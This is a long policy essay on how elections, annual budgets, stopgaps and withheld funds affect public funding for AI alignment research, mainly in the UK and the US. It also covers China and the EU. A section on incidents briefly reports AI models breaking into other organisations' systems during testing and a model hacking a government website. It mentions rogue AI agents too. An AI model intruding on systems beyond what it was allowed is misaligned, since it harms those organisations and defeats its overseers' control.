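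Changes of leader have slower effects. Brender and Drazen (2013) studied data from 71 democracies between 1972 and 2009 and found that replacing a leader did not significantly change the mix of spending in the short run. Over the medium term, replacing a leader was associated with larger shifts, mainly in developed countries. A new government inherits budgets, contracts and staff, and needs time to change them.

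Few studies test public research budgets directly. In one of the closest, Leonardo Baccini and Johannes Urpelainen (2012) studied public spending on energy research in industrialised countries from 1981 to 2007. Spending was more volatile where many parties shared the legislature and after governments shifted to the left. This is evidence that politics affects how steadily governments fund research, but it does not show that budgets fall before elections. Energy research also includes expensive demonstration plants, which are easier to start and cancel than the work of a small group of theorists.

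The best evidence for the first premise comes from disaster policy. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with federal disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before one, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Alignment research resembles preparation, which gives some reason to expect a permanent funding shortfall, even if funding doesn't rise and fall with elections.

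### AISI and the 2024 election

AISI has worked under two parties and three prime ministers. It began in April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to develop British expertise in the large AI models behind chatbots and to promote their safe use. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes as the world's first publicly backed body of its kind. The government promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024-25 level for the rest of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed the money, but this promise did not bind the next government.

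The last Budget before the election, in March 2024, gives mixed support to the theory. Its main giveaway was a cut in National Insurance, a tax on earnings, which workers would see in their pay within weeks. But according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, it also gave the Alan Turing Institute an extra £50 million over five years, which seems unlikely to have won many votes. AISI received only a progress update. The five-year award did not protect the institute's research agenda, since Labour's technology secretary demanded a shift towards defence the following year.

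The Conservatives announced the Systemic Safety Grants the same week Sunak called the election. Labour won on 4 July 2024, kept AISI running, and opened the grants to applicants in October.

Other AI projects fared worse. In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had not set aside the money. Ten months later, according to Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer there. The university ended up with nearly the same sum, so this was volatility in funding more than a cut.

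AISI may have escaped cuts because it cost little and already had staff. Labour had also promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, and it would need people who could test those models.

The main decisions about AISI do not follow the electoral calendar closely:

| Date | Decision | Distance from a general election |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce | 14 months before |
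| November 2023 | Institute founded | 8 months before |
| February 2025 | New name and priorities | 7 months after |
| June 2025 | £240 million reported in the Spending Review | 11 months after |
| October 2026 | Additional £120 million in the Budget | 28 months after, and up to 34 months before the next |

Neither of AISI's two largest reported funding settlements came near an election. This is weak evidence against a simple election cycle in its level of funding, because one institute with five important dates could match or miss almost any pattern by chance.

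### A new name

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He did not need a new law, because the institute is a directorate of DSIT with no separate legal status.

The institute's original brief ranged from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humanity losing control of AI. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that the government also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which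 would work with the Home Office.

People disagreed about how much this changed AISI's work. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insists that the work "won't change", while Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, is among the critics. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Dropping bias narrowed the stated brief, but neither bias nor free speech is the core of alignment research, and Kyle's list of threats did not rule out work on systems that escape their designers' control.

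AISI's actions after its name changed are better evidence of its commitment to alignment than the name itself. It opened the security-focused Challenge Fund in March 2025 and the Alignment Project, its largest grant programme on alignment, in July. AISI is unlikely to have been abandoning alignment if it launched that programme five months after the change. Its public priorities shifted towards crime and national security with the new name, while its grants moved towards basic research.

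Domestic politics may still explain the wording. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, Kyle said the change was part of the Plan for Change, a set of measurable goals that Labour wanted to meet by the end of the current Parliament. This gave ministers an electoral deadline. Voters also already worry about fraud and child abuse, but not about how optimisers behave. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it presented the project as support for the plan too. Ministers seem to have fitted alignment theory into a programme of short-term goals.

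Another possible explanation is that Kyle had Washington in mind at least as much as British voters. Three days before he spoke, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told an AI summit in Paris that governments were often too risk-averse. Fortune thought Kyle's message was very similar when he talked of helping to "unleash AI and grow the economy". In his written statement to Parliament, DSIT's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle called on the democratic world to rally together to keep its lead in AI.

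### Checking the £240 million

The June 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, as Out-Law News and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The money was part of a £2 billion allocation for the government's AI plan. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If AISI's share covers the same period, it averages £60 million a year.

An opinion column in Mint gives AISI's annual budget as about £66 million. This is close enough to be plausible, but over four years it would come to £264 million, not £240 million. The figure may be for a single year, or AISI may have other income. Either way, the £66 million is not in addition to the £240 million.

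It is also unclear whether the £100 million for the original taskforce covered two years or three. If it covered two, AISI's annual funding has risen from £50 million to about £60 million, and the rise is larger if it covered three. Neither calculation is evidence that Labour cut the institute's funding after taking office.

These figures also don't show how much AISI spends on alignment. As Irving's experience suggests, an institute can keep its £60 million and still move researchers from theory to testing. That would reduce alignment research, but the reduction would not appear in a Spending Review.

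In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK government said UKRI would invest over £14 billion in curiosity-driven research over the Spending Review period and £8 billion in government priorities, which aim to attract private investment in the short to medium term. These plans suggest that elected politicians don't always choose quick results. Universities and learned societies support curiosity-driven research, and governments have funded it for decades. Researchers in alignment theory can compete for some of this money, but none of it is reserved for the field.

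### A new prime minister and £120 million

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 without a general election. AISI's future depends on ministers, so such a change can matter to it as much as a new party in power. Despite the pressure on departments' budgets, AISI did well in the first Budget from Burnham and his chancellor, John Healey. Kanishka Narayan also stayed on as AI minister.

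HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, published on 24 October 2026, and Healey confirmed it in the Budget four days later. The announcement does not give a period for this money, though it does for some other items, such as the £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, which will study the effects of AI on jobs and growth.

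The missing time period makes a big difference. Suppose AISI already has £60 million a year until 2029-30. If the extra £120 million is spread evenly over the last three of those years, its annual budget rises to £100 million and stays there. If the Treasury pays it all in 2027-28, AISI has £180 million that year and £60 million the year after. The total is £360 million over four years in both cases, but only the first would let AISI hire with much confidence. In the second, it would do better to buy computing time or commit the money to long grants at the start.

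None of the £120 million appears to be reserved for basic research. HM Treasury says the money is for testing and research to understand AI's capabilities and risks, and for technical standards to reduce those risks. AISI could spend part of it on alignment theory, which would count as research, or spend all of it on testing, which will need more staff as companies release more capable models.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a review by the technology industry's trade body, adds up the Budget's AI security measures to more than £415 million. AISI gets 29% of that. The rest goes to biosecurity, AI systems that defend against cyberattacks, and a centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure. All three could do valuable work, but little of it is likely to be alignment research.

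*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) later gave a larger total. It said the Budget had put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. The £500 million is not AISI's budget. The £200 million is less than the £240 million AISI alone reportedly received in that review, so the two announcements must count different things.

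The package partly fits Rogoff's theory. A prime minister who has not won a general election has more reason than most to prove himself quickly, and nearly three-quarters of techUK's £415 million goes to initiatives with new names. Healey also offered a £15 million prize for AI that solves common problems, starting with health. However, the second-largest sum in the security package went to AISI, an existing institute with little public profile.

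Later decisions will determine whether the increase lasts. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says the government will set out its longer-term vision in a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review. If that review takes place in 2027 as planned, it could change AISI's budget well before the next election is due.

### Incidents as a rival explanation

Elections may not be what moves this money. Governments might simply pay more for AI safety after something goes wrong, whatever the electoral calendar.

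The October 2026 Budget followed several months of incidents involving AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes these events as background to the new funding.

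The Budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, the trade magazine Professional Security (2026) reported. The unit looks like a direct response to recent events, since there would have been much less reason to create it a year earlier.

The Treasury announced AISI's £120 million only two days after the PHP shutdowns, and a Budget of this size takes longer than that to negotiate. The shutdowns may have helped ministers present the funding, but they were probably not the reason the Treasury provided it. The summer's incidents are more plausible causes.

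Some of the package has other origins. The National Cyber Security Centre first announced the National Cyber Shield in May, before the summer's incidents, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The trade body techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, and called the increase a "welcome win". techUK has an interest in taking credit, and ministers might have increased the funding anyway, but the request shows that AISI had supporters in the industry whose models it tests.

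The incident theory also doesn't explain AISI's earlier funding well. The £240 million came in June 2025, a year before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The £100 million taskforce followed the release of ChatGPT and a rush of public interest in AI, not an accident. A better version of the theory is that AI safety gets money when politicians and voters suddenly pay attention to AI, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

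Burnham seems to have noticed the change in attention himself. On 30 November 2026, he said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). A few days earlier, there had been a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry that he believed AI had assisted. The attack came too late to affect the October Budget, but it could influence the next spending review.

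AISI can also turn attention into a demand for research. Burnham cited a letter in which the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is close to calling for more basic alignment research. AISI would benefit from more funding, so ministers should not rely on its opinion alone, but it has better access to the leading models than most outsiders.

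Burnham then proposed four international guardrails. The first, on the alignment problem, was that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. He committed to a cabinet committee, new standards and help with evaluating models, but not to any new money for research into how to meet the first guardrail, including alignment theory.

An incident can increase research funding but distort how it is divided between fields. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) increased its annual spending on biodefence research from about $50 million to more than $1.5 billion within a few years. Some of that money paid for basic biology. But in 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the agency was diverting support from basic research on other microbes. They counted a 41% fall in grants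 for research on microbes used as general models. NIH leaders disputed their interpretation, and part of the fall may have had other causes.

Governments may likewise respond to rogue agents by funding monitoring, investigation and cyber defence, and leave little money for finding out why agents go rogue. Attention may also fade. Public spending on energy research in rich countries rose after the oil shocks of the 1970s, then fell by about half over the next two decades as oil became cheap again. A researcher who starts a doctorate when concern is high may be looking for a job after that concern has faded.

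Incidents and elections can jointly affect funding. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief after a disaster, so a minister facing re-election has a stronger reason to respond to an AI incident than to prevent one. Comparing countries that faced the same incident at different points in their electoral cycles could separate the two effects. The 2026 incidents involved systems used around the world, so this comparison may become possible once several governments have published their budgets.

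### China

If competitive elections were the main reason governments neglect basic alignment research, a country without them should do better. China's national leaders do not face competitive elections and plan in five-year periods, so in principle they could fund work on a theorem that takes fifteen years to prove.

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main national funder of basic research in universities, has funded some work relevant to AI safety. One of its major research plans, which began in the early 2020s, supports explainable and general-purpose AI methods, including research on how deep learning works. Understanding why a neural network gives an answer may help with alignment. But the plan also aims to produce a more capable next generation of AI, so the research could also advance AI capabilities substantially.

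NSFC has explicitly funded alignment on a much smaller scale. Around the start of 2024, it called for basic research on six generative AI topics, including strategies for aligning large models with human values and safety. Each project could receive about 500,000 yuan (roughly £55,000), about an eighth of the average Alignment Project award, though universities usually pay professors' salaries separately from Chinese grants of this kind.

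The Chinese government supports safety research in other ways, for example through state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published tests of risks from advanced models. People outside government cannot easily calculate the total spending, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A project on AI *anquan* may concern deceptive models, data protection or preventing a chatbot from producing banned political content.

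Judging by public evidence, the absence of elections in China has not produced an obvious surge of money for alignment theory. China does not favour basic research in general, either. In recent years, basic research has made up only about 6% or 7% of the country's total R&D spending, compared with around 15% in the United States. Much of that gap reflects how much Chinese companies spend on development, so it does not directly measure officials' preferences.

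Chinese officials also have short timetables. Gang Guo (2009) studied more than 2,000 Chinese counties from 1997 to 2002 and found that local government spending per person grew fastest in a leader's third and fourth years in office. Local leaders want promotion, and their superiors reward achievements that are visible before the promotion decision. This incentive is much like the one Rogoff described, except that the leaders need to impress their superiors rather than voters.

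County leaders do not run NSFC, so Guo's result does not explain the size of its alignment grants. China also entered the race to build the most powerful models later than the United States, and its leaders may have been less worried about losing control of such models. Still, the comparison makes it harder to blame elections alone, because any official whose career depends on a decision in the next few years has a reason to prefer results that arrive before that decision.

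## Annual budgets, stopgaps and withheld money

Slow research can lose time and money even when no politician objects to it. Congress usually passes an American agency's annual appropriation late. Until then the agency does not know how much it can spend, so its managers put off new grants. This has happened at NSF since 2025. In the same period NSF also deliberately withheld research money, so a researcher waiting for a decision could not easily tell whether the late budget or the withholding was causing the delay.

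### Fiscal year 2026, from request to law

The process for fiscal year 2026 started in May 2025, five months before the year itself, with President Trump's budget request.

| Date | Step | NSF's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | President's request | About $3.9 billion |
| 17 July 2025 | Senate committee's bill | $9.0 billion |
| 12 September 2025 | House committee's bill | About $7 billion |
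| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Shutdown | Closed |
| 12 November 2025 to late January 2026 | Continuing resolution | Previous year's rate |
| Late January 2026 | Full-year law | About $8.75 billion |
| Mid-June 2026 | Some NSF units learn their budgets | Three and a half months left to spend them |
| 30 September 2026 | End of the year | $1.4 billion of research money reportedly withheld |

Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by about 57%. Such requests are not binding, and the Republican-controlled appropriations committees in both chambers proposed smaller cuts. The Senate committee's bill would have cut the budget by only 0.7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The House committee accepted less than half of the cut Trump requested.

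Congress had passed no spending bills by 1 October, and much of the government shut down for 43 days. The main dispute was over health insurance subsidies, not science. Buntz (2025), in *NSF turns 75 with its doors closed*, reported that about three-quarters of NSF's staff were furloughed. Researchers who already had grants could mostly keep working, but NSF could not make new awards.

A continuing resolution then reopened the government and funded it until 30 January. In early January, negotiators from both parties published a joint bill that rejected the 57% cut (FedScoop, *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*). The House passed it on 8 January and the Senate a week later (Eos, *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills*, 2026). NSF lost nearly 4% of its budget.

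NSF had done fairly well in its level of funding. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026), who has spent much of his career arguing for NSF, sees this as part of a longer pattern. He thinks the agency has lost standing with the White House over the past twenty years while the appropriations committees kept defending it. But the money for 2026 arrived almost four months into the year, and even then NSF's programme managers could not spend it.

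### From law to laboratory

After Congress appropriates money, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must apportion it, which means releasing it into the agency's accounts. The agency then divides it among its units. Apportionment is normally routine, so few people outside government pay attention to it. Lieberman (2026), in *White House Blocks $2 Billion for Education*, found that under earlier presidents OMB nearly always finished within a month and a half. In 2026 it took more than four months to release the full amounts for 31 education programmes. By September it had released less than half of the $790 million that Congress had approved for the Institute of Education Sciences, which funds research on schools.

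Some NSF units also waited until mid-June to learn their 2026 budgets, five months after Congress had approved the agency's appropriation, according to an internal memo quoted in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. Programme managers are reluctant to recommend a proposal before they know how much they have to spend. By 15 June, NSF had made about an eighth as many new grants as it had a year earlier.

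Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks federal research grants, found no NSF awards between 4 and 12 June and called the pause unprecedented in modern times. In a July letter published by Rep. Houlahan's office (2026), members of Congress passed on complaints from universities in Pennsylvania and wrote that NSF had still not dealt with many applications it would normally have settled by then.

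A grant that arrives a few months late can easily delay research by a year. Most American universities ask prospective doctoral students to accept or decline an offer by 15 April. A professor who wins a grant to study how neural networks pick up unintended goals can recruit a student to start that autumn if she hears in March. By August, the best candidates have gone elsewhere, and she may have to wait for the next year's applicants.

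NIH, the medical research agency, has had similar delays. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) reports that the agency committed its 2025 money about 44 days later than the average for the previous four years. In early July 2026 it was 42 days behind. Jennifer Troyer, a former NIH official who saw awards stopped after she had signed them, blames part of the delay on an extra layer of political review.

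By September, NIH had committed $32.8 billion and was on course to match the previous year's total. The delays therefore mostly changed when NIH-funded researchers got their money during the year, but NSF did not catch up.

### The missing $1.4 billion

With two weeks of the fiscal year left, NSF had awarded 6,200 grants, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) puts the value of NSF's commitments at $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion. The fall affected subjects that alignment theorists depend on. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that awards in the mathematics and physical sciences division were at their lowest since the 1980s.

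In August, Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) reported that NSF had withheld $1 billion for a special White House project. On 2 October, the New York Times put the sum at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of NSF's main research budget, in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

Officials gave conflicting explanations. NSF staff at first told the office of Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, that they intended to spend the money and were late because Congress had been late. At a July hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, denied that anyone was redirecting NSF's funds, FedScoop reported. After the New York Times article, an NSF spokesman said the agency had moved the money to priorities that fit the administration's wider plans. UA.News' *Lofgren questions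 NSF over $1.4 billion for research* names artificial intelligence and quantum computing as the likely beneficiaries.

The late budget is a poor explanation for a shortfall this large. Congress passed NSF's 2024 budget in March 2024, about six weeks later in the year than the 2026 budget, and NSF still made roughly 11,000 new research grants. It could have done much better in 2026 if its leaders had wanted to. The late budget did make the diversion harder to detect, because for several months a merely slow agency would have looked much the same.

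The researchers may still get the money. Congress gave NSF until the end of September 2027 to commit its 2026 research funds, so what it had not committed by 30 September 2026 did not go back to the Treasury.

The president can also keep appropriated money from being spent. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, he can ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and hold the money for 45 days while it considers the request. If he asks shortly before the money expires, it lapses even if Congress never agrees. According to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*, Trump used this tactic, called a pocket rescission, in 2025 and again in September 2026. Before that, no president had done so since 1977. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, considers the tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court has not made a final decision on it. Neither rescission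 appears to have targeted NSF, but its leftover 2026 money will be vulnerable to the same tactic in the weeks before it expires.

NSF has also shifted research money between its directorates. Its main research account was about $7.18 billion in both 2024 and 2026, but within it the directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships grew by 46%, while the six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. Widder (2026), in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition*, points out that Congress had told NSF not to cut any directorate more than 5% below its 2024 level. All six fell further, including the computer science directorate, where an academic working on alignment would most naturally apply.

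These cuts probably removed little alignment research directly, because NSF funds so little of it. $1.4 billion would pay for 1,400 projects at around $1 million each, the size of the grants in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, but nearly all of them would have been on other subjects. Some alignment researchers could even benefit if the administration spends the withheld money on AI and they do the sort of research that the new programmes fund. One of these programmes, X-Labs, is a $1.5 billion scheme for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. Eos reports that some people familiar with the cuts suspect NSF made them partly to pay for X-Labs.

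### Fiscal year 2027: the same again

In the next budget request, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), dated 3 April 2026, the president asked for about $3.96 billion, a cut of 55%. The House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. The Senate committee didn't publish its figure until 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year had started, ending what McKenzie (2026) called a long delay in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*.

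Congress avoided a shutdown in October by passing a stopgap, which Trump signed on 2 September and which lasts until 11 December. According to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, members wanted to avoid a funding fight before the midterm elections in November. The election clearly affected the date of the budget decision, but so far it hasn't changed the amount.

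The election result has also given some members of Congress a reason to delay further. Democrats won both chambers and will take control on 3 January. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wants another stopgap that lasts into 2027 so that her party can negotiate from a stronger position, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Murray has been one of NSF's strongest defenders, and the delay could eventually get the agency a better budget, but it would have to wait longer for one.

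*Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* (IBTimes UK) reported that none of the twelve regular spending bills for 2027 had become law by 30 November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a Republican senator who expected a stopgap until February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested 31 March. The parties still had no deal on 4 December. The biggest obstacle was a Democratic demand to limit spending on the war with Iran, according to *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026). NSF will close again if the talks fail.

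Even without a shutdown, a careful manager has good reason to hold back grants. Suppose a stopgap runs until 31 March and NSF spends steadily at last year's rate of $8.75 billion a year. It will have used almost $4.4 billion by then. If Congress settles on the House's $7 billion, only about $2.6 billion will remain for the second half of the year, 40% less than NSF spent in the first. To avoid that risk, the manager can spend as if Congress had adopted the House's figure. But if Congress adopts the Senate's higher figure, she will have to commit a lot of money in a hurry during the summer.

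New programmes suffer most from stopgaps, which usually forbid starting them. If the next stopgap lasts until the end of March 2027, NSF will have spent more than half of the eighteen months from October 2025 either closed or under a stopgap. Even with support from both parties, a proposed NSF programme on alignment might have been unable to start during that time.

Stopgaps do have advantages for researchers. One that lasted all year would fund NSF at last year's rate, which is more than twice what the president requested and 25% above the House figure. Congress can also use stopgaps to protect research. The September bill paused a plan to give political appointees control over science grants (Kovac, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*).

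### US CAISI's ten million dollars

US CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), depends on the same annual bills. Congress has provided about $10 million for the centre in each of three years. For 2026 it provided "up to" $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

This funding is steady but small. At 2025 exchange rates, $10 million is about £7.5 million, roughly an eighth of what AISI gets in an average year. The comparison slightly understates US CAISI's resources, since it can also call on other NIST staff and laboratories.

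Most of the $10 million does not pay for basic research. Congress told the agency to evaluate the abilities of American and Chinese AI models, and the centre mainly tests models and helps develop standards. An American mathematician who wants to prove a theorem about weak judges would do better to apply to NSF or a British fund.

House bill H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for US CAISI. Its sponsor's estimate of $100 million matches the bill if it covers five years, but if it describes what the centre needs in a single year, the bill would authorise a fifth of that.

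In either case, Congress would still have to appropriate the money after authorising it. Widder recalls that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $81 billion for NSF over five years, or about $16 billion a year. NSF's 2026 appropriation was a little over half of that. If Congress gave US CAISI the same share of its authorised funding, the centre would get about $11 million a year, hardly more than it has now.

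The bill would still be useful, though it might do more for US CAISI's survival than for its budget. Officials created the centre, and a later administration could close it or give it different work much more easily than if a law defined its purpose.

### Ten grants a year or fifty at once

The harm that a late or smaller budget does to existing projects depends on when the funder sets the money aside. Suppose a government has £10 million a year for alignment research and awards five-year grants of £1 million each.

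A funder with £10 million a year for five-year grants of £1 million each can start ten projects a year if it sets aside the full sum at the start of each grant. Paying each grant in yearly instalments of £200,000 would let it start 50 projects in the first year, but their later instalments would use up the whole budget for the next four years, leaving no money for new projects.

Now suppose ministers halve the budget in the third year and never restore it.

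| Over the first five years | Paid in full at the start | Paid yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | £35 million | £35 million |
| Projects started in year one | 10 | 50 |
| Projects started in year two | 10 | None |
| Projects started in years three to five | 15 | None |
| Projects that the cut stops | None | 25, after two years each |
| Projects with money to finish | 35 | 25 |

If the government pays for each project at the start, the 20 existing projects continue unaffected and only future applicants lose out. If it pays yearly, it can afford only 25 of the 50 projects it has started, and it has already spent £10 million on the other 25. Some of those teams may have learned something useful in two years, but a theorist with an unfinished proof may have little to publish.

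The yearly method, however, funds more research early on. In its first two years it pays for 100 project-years, compared with 30 under the method that pays at the start. By the end of year five, even after the cut, the yearly method has paid for 175 project-years and the other for 120. The other method will eventually reach 175 too, but some of its money is still reserved for projects that are running. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a government might reasonably choose more research now and accept the risk of unfinished projects.

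A funder that pays yearly would usually stagger its grants, starting ten projects a year until it had 50 under way. Halving its budget would then do slightly less damage, because ten projects would be about to finish. But the other 40 would need £8 million and the funder would have only £5 million, so it would have to stop 15 of them and turn away every new applicant.

Switching from yearly payments to payment at the start is also painful. In the first year of the change, our funder still owes £8 million to its 40 existing projects, so the remaining £2 million pays for two new grants instead of ten. It can afford four the next year, then six, then eight, and gets back to ten in the fifth year. Over the first four years, 20 fewer projects start than would have under yearly payments, even though the total budget stays the same.

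Something similar has happened in the United States. In 2025, NIH began paying some grants in full at the start, and The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026) reports that new awards fell 24% that year. NSF committed about as much money in 2025 as in 2024, but its new research grants fell from 11,000 to 8,800, according to Briefly's *Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025*. An agency that pays more of each grant at the start can spend its whole budget while funding far fewer researchers. This is unlikely to explain all of the decline, since both agencies were also cancelling and delaying grants.

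Paying for projects in full at the start also makes the next budget politically easier to cut. When an agency owes money to thousands of existing projects, a large cut forces it to stop some of them, and their universities complain to Congress. If it has already paid for those projects, the cut falls on researchers who have not yet won grants and may not know that they would have.

### Four chances to stop

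Smaller risks also matter to a researcher on a yearly grant. A five-year project needs four renewals after its first year. If each has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting all four is about 66% (0.9⁴), so about one project in three would end early. To have a 90% chance of finishing, the project would need about a 97% chance of success at each renewal.

This calculation treats the renewals as independent, but a bad budget threatens every project at once. A funder might renew nearly all its grants for several years and then stop a large share of them in a single year. That is worse for the field, because the researchers who lose their jobs all look for new ones at the same time. A researcher's chance of finishing could be higher or lower than 66%, depending on how often bad years come.

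Longer projects are also at greater risk because they need more renewals. An applied team that needs one renewal has a 90% chance of finishing. Even if a minister treats both teams the same way, a theory team with a longer project is more than three times as likely to lose its funding before it finishes. Researchers who understand this will tend to propose shorter projects, which will change the mix of research without anyone deciding that it should.

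### What a funding gap does to a career

A late grant can do harm even if it arrives in the end. The best evidence comes from *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, by Wei Yang Tham, Joseph Staudt, Elisabeth Perlman and Stephanie Cheng (2024). They studied people who worked in university laboratories funded by NIH's standard research grant, the R01. Laboratories can apply to renew an R01, but sometimes the old grant runs out before the new one starts.

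Tham and his co-authors linked university payroll records to tax and census data so they could follow people after they left the university. They compared staff in laboratories whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days with staff in those whose funding continued, before and after the gap. They concentrated on laboratories with only one such grant, because these had no other such grant to cover the gap.

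A funding gap raised the probability that someone was no longer working in the United States by three percentage points, an increase of about 40%. Around half of these people seem to have left the country for good, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than their peers with continuous funding. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and other staff without a permanent post suffered most.

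The damage came from a delay in funding. The government eventually paid for the research but still lost some of the people it had trained to do it, and they belonged to the group on which a young field depends most. The difference was only three percentage points, and most people's careers survived.

The results come from medical research, and AI researchers are in a different position. A biologist who leaves a university laboratory may struggle to find similar work, while a good machine-learning researcher can usually find a job that pays far more. An alignment researcher whose grant lapses is therefore less likely than a biologist to lose income, and may be more likely to leave publicly funded research. She can still work on alignment if she joins a safety team at an AI company or a well-funded non-profit such as Resolution. If she takes a job making chatbots faster instead, the field loses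 a researcher and the government has in effect subsidised the training of a capability researcher.

The effect also depends on what other funding a laboratory has. A professor with three grants can move a student from one to another for two months, but an independent theorist with a single award can't do this, nor can a small team that a short government scheme has just brought into the field.

### Longer budgets in Britain and Europe

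Other governments set research budgets for longer periods, which removes some of these problems. In Britain, UKRI has a settlement of about £38.6 billion for the four years from April 2026, so it can plan a 2028 funding competition with a fairly good idea of its budget. Disagreements in Parliament also do not shut down the British government.

A four-year settlement still arrives in annual portions, and the Treasury restricts how much a department can carry over from one year to the next, so an official with money left in February has a reason to prefer projects that can spend it by the end of March. The settlement doesn't remove the pressure that may have encouraged AISI to offer four-month grants.

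A fixed total does not guarantee stability inside UKRI either. It protects researchers from Treasury cuts more than from losing money to other researchers. Early in 2026, several of UKRI's research councils paused some grant competitions while UKRI reorganised its spending. The council that pays for particle physics and astronomy asked research teams to plan for deep cuts, partly because its facilities and international subscriptions had become more expensive. UKRI's total budget was growing at the time.

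The settlement is also rigid. Ministers agreed its overall size in June 2025, a year before AI models began breaking into other organisations' systems. UKRI can move money towards alignment, but much of its budget is already committed to long grants, institutes and large machines, so a big increase for one field has to come from money for new competitions in others. Annual budgets make research less secure, but they also let a government change its plans quickly. The government responded to the break-ins in October 2026 by giving AISI new money in the annual Budget.

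The European Union plans even further ahead, with a seven-year budget framework that currently runs from 2021 to 2027. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, started with about €95.5 billion for the whole period. The European Research Council funds basic research in any subject, with grants that can last up to five years. The EU commits the money when it signs the grant, so a project that starts in 2027 can run into the next framework without a new political decision.

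A national government can rarely divert this money on its own, because changing the framework requires all 27 governments to agree. In February 2024 they agreed to take €2.1 billion from Horizon Europe to help pay for support to Ukraine and other priorities. That was about 2% of the programme, a far smaller share than NSF withheld from its research budget in a single year.

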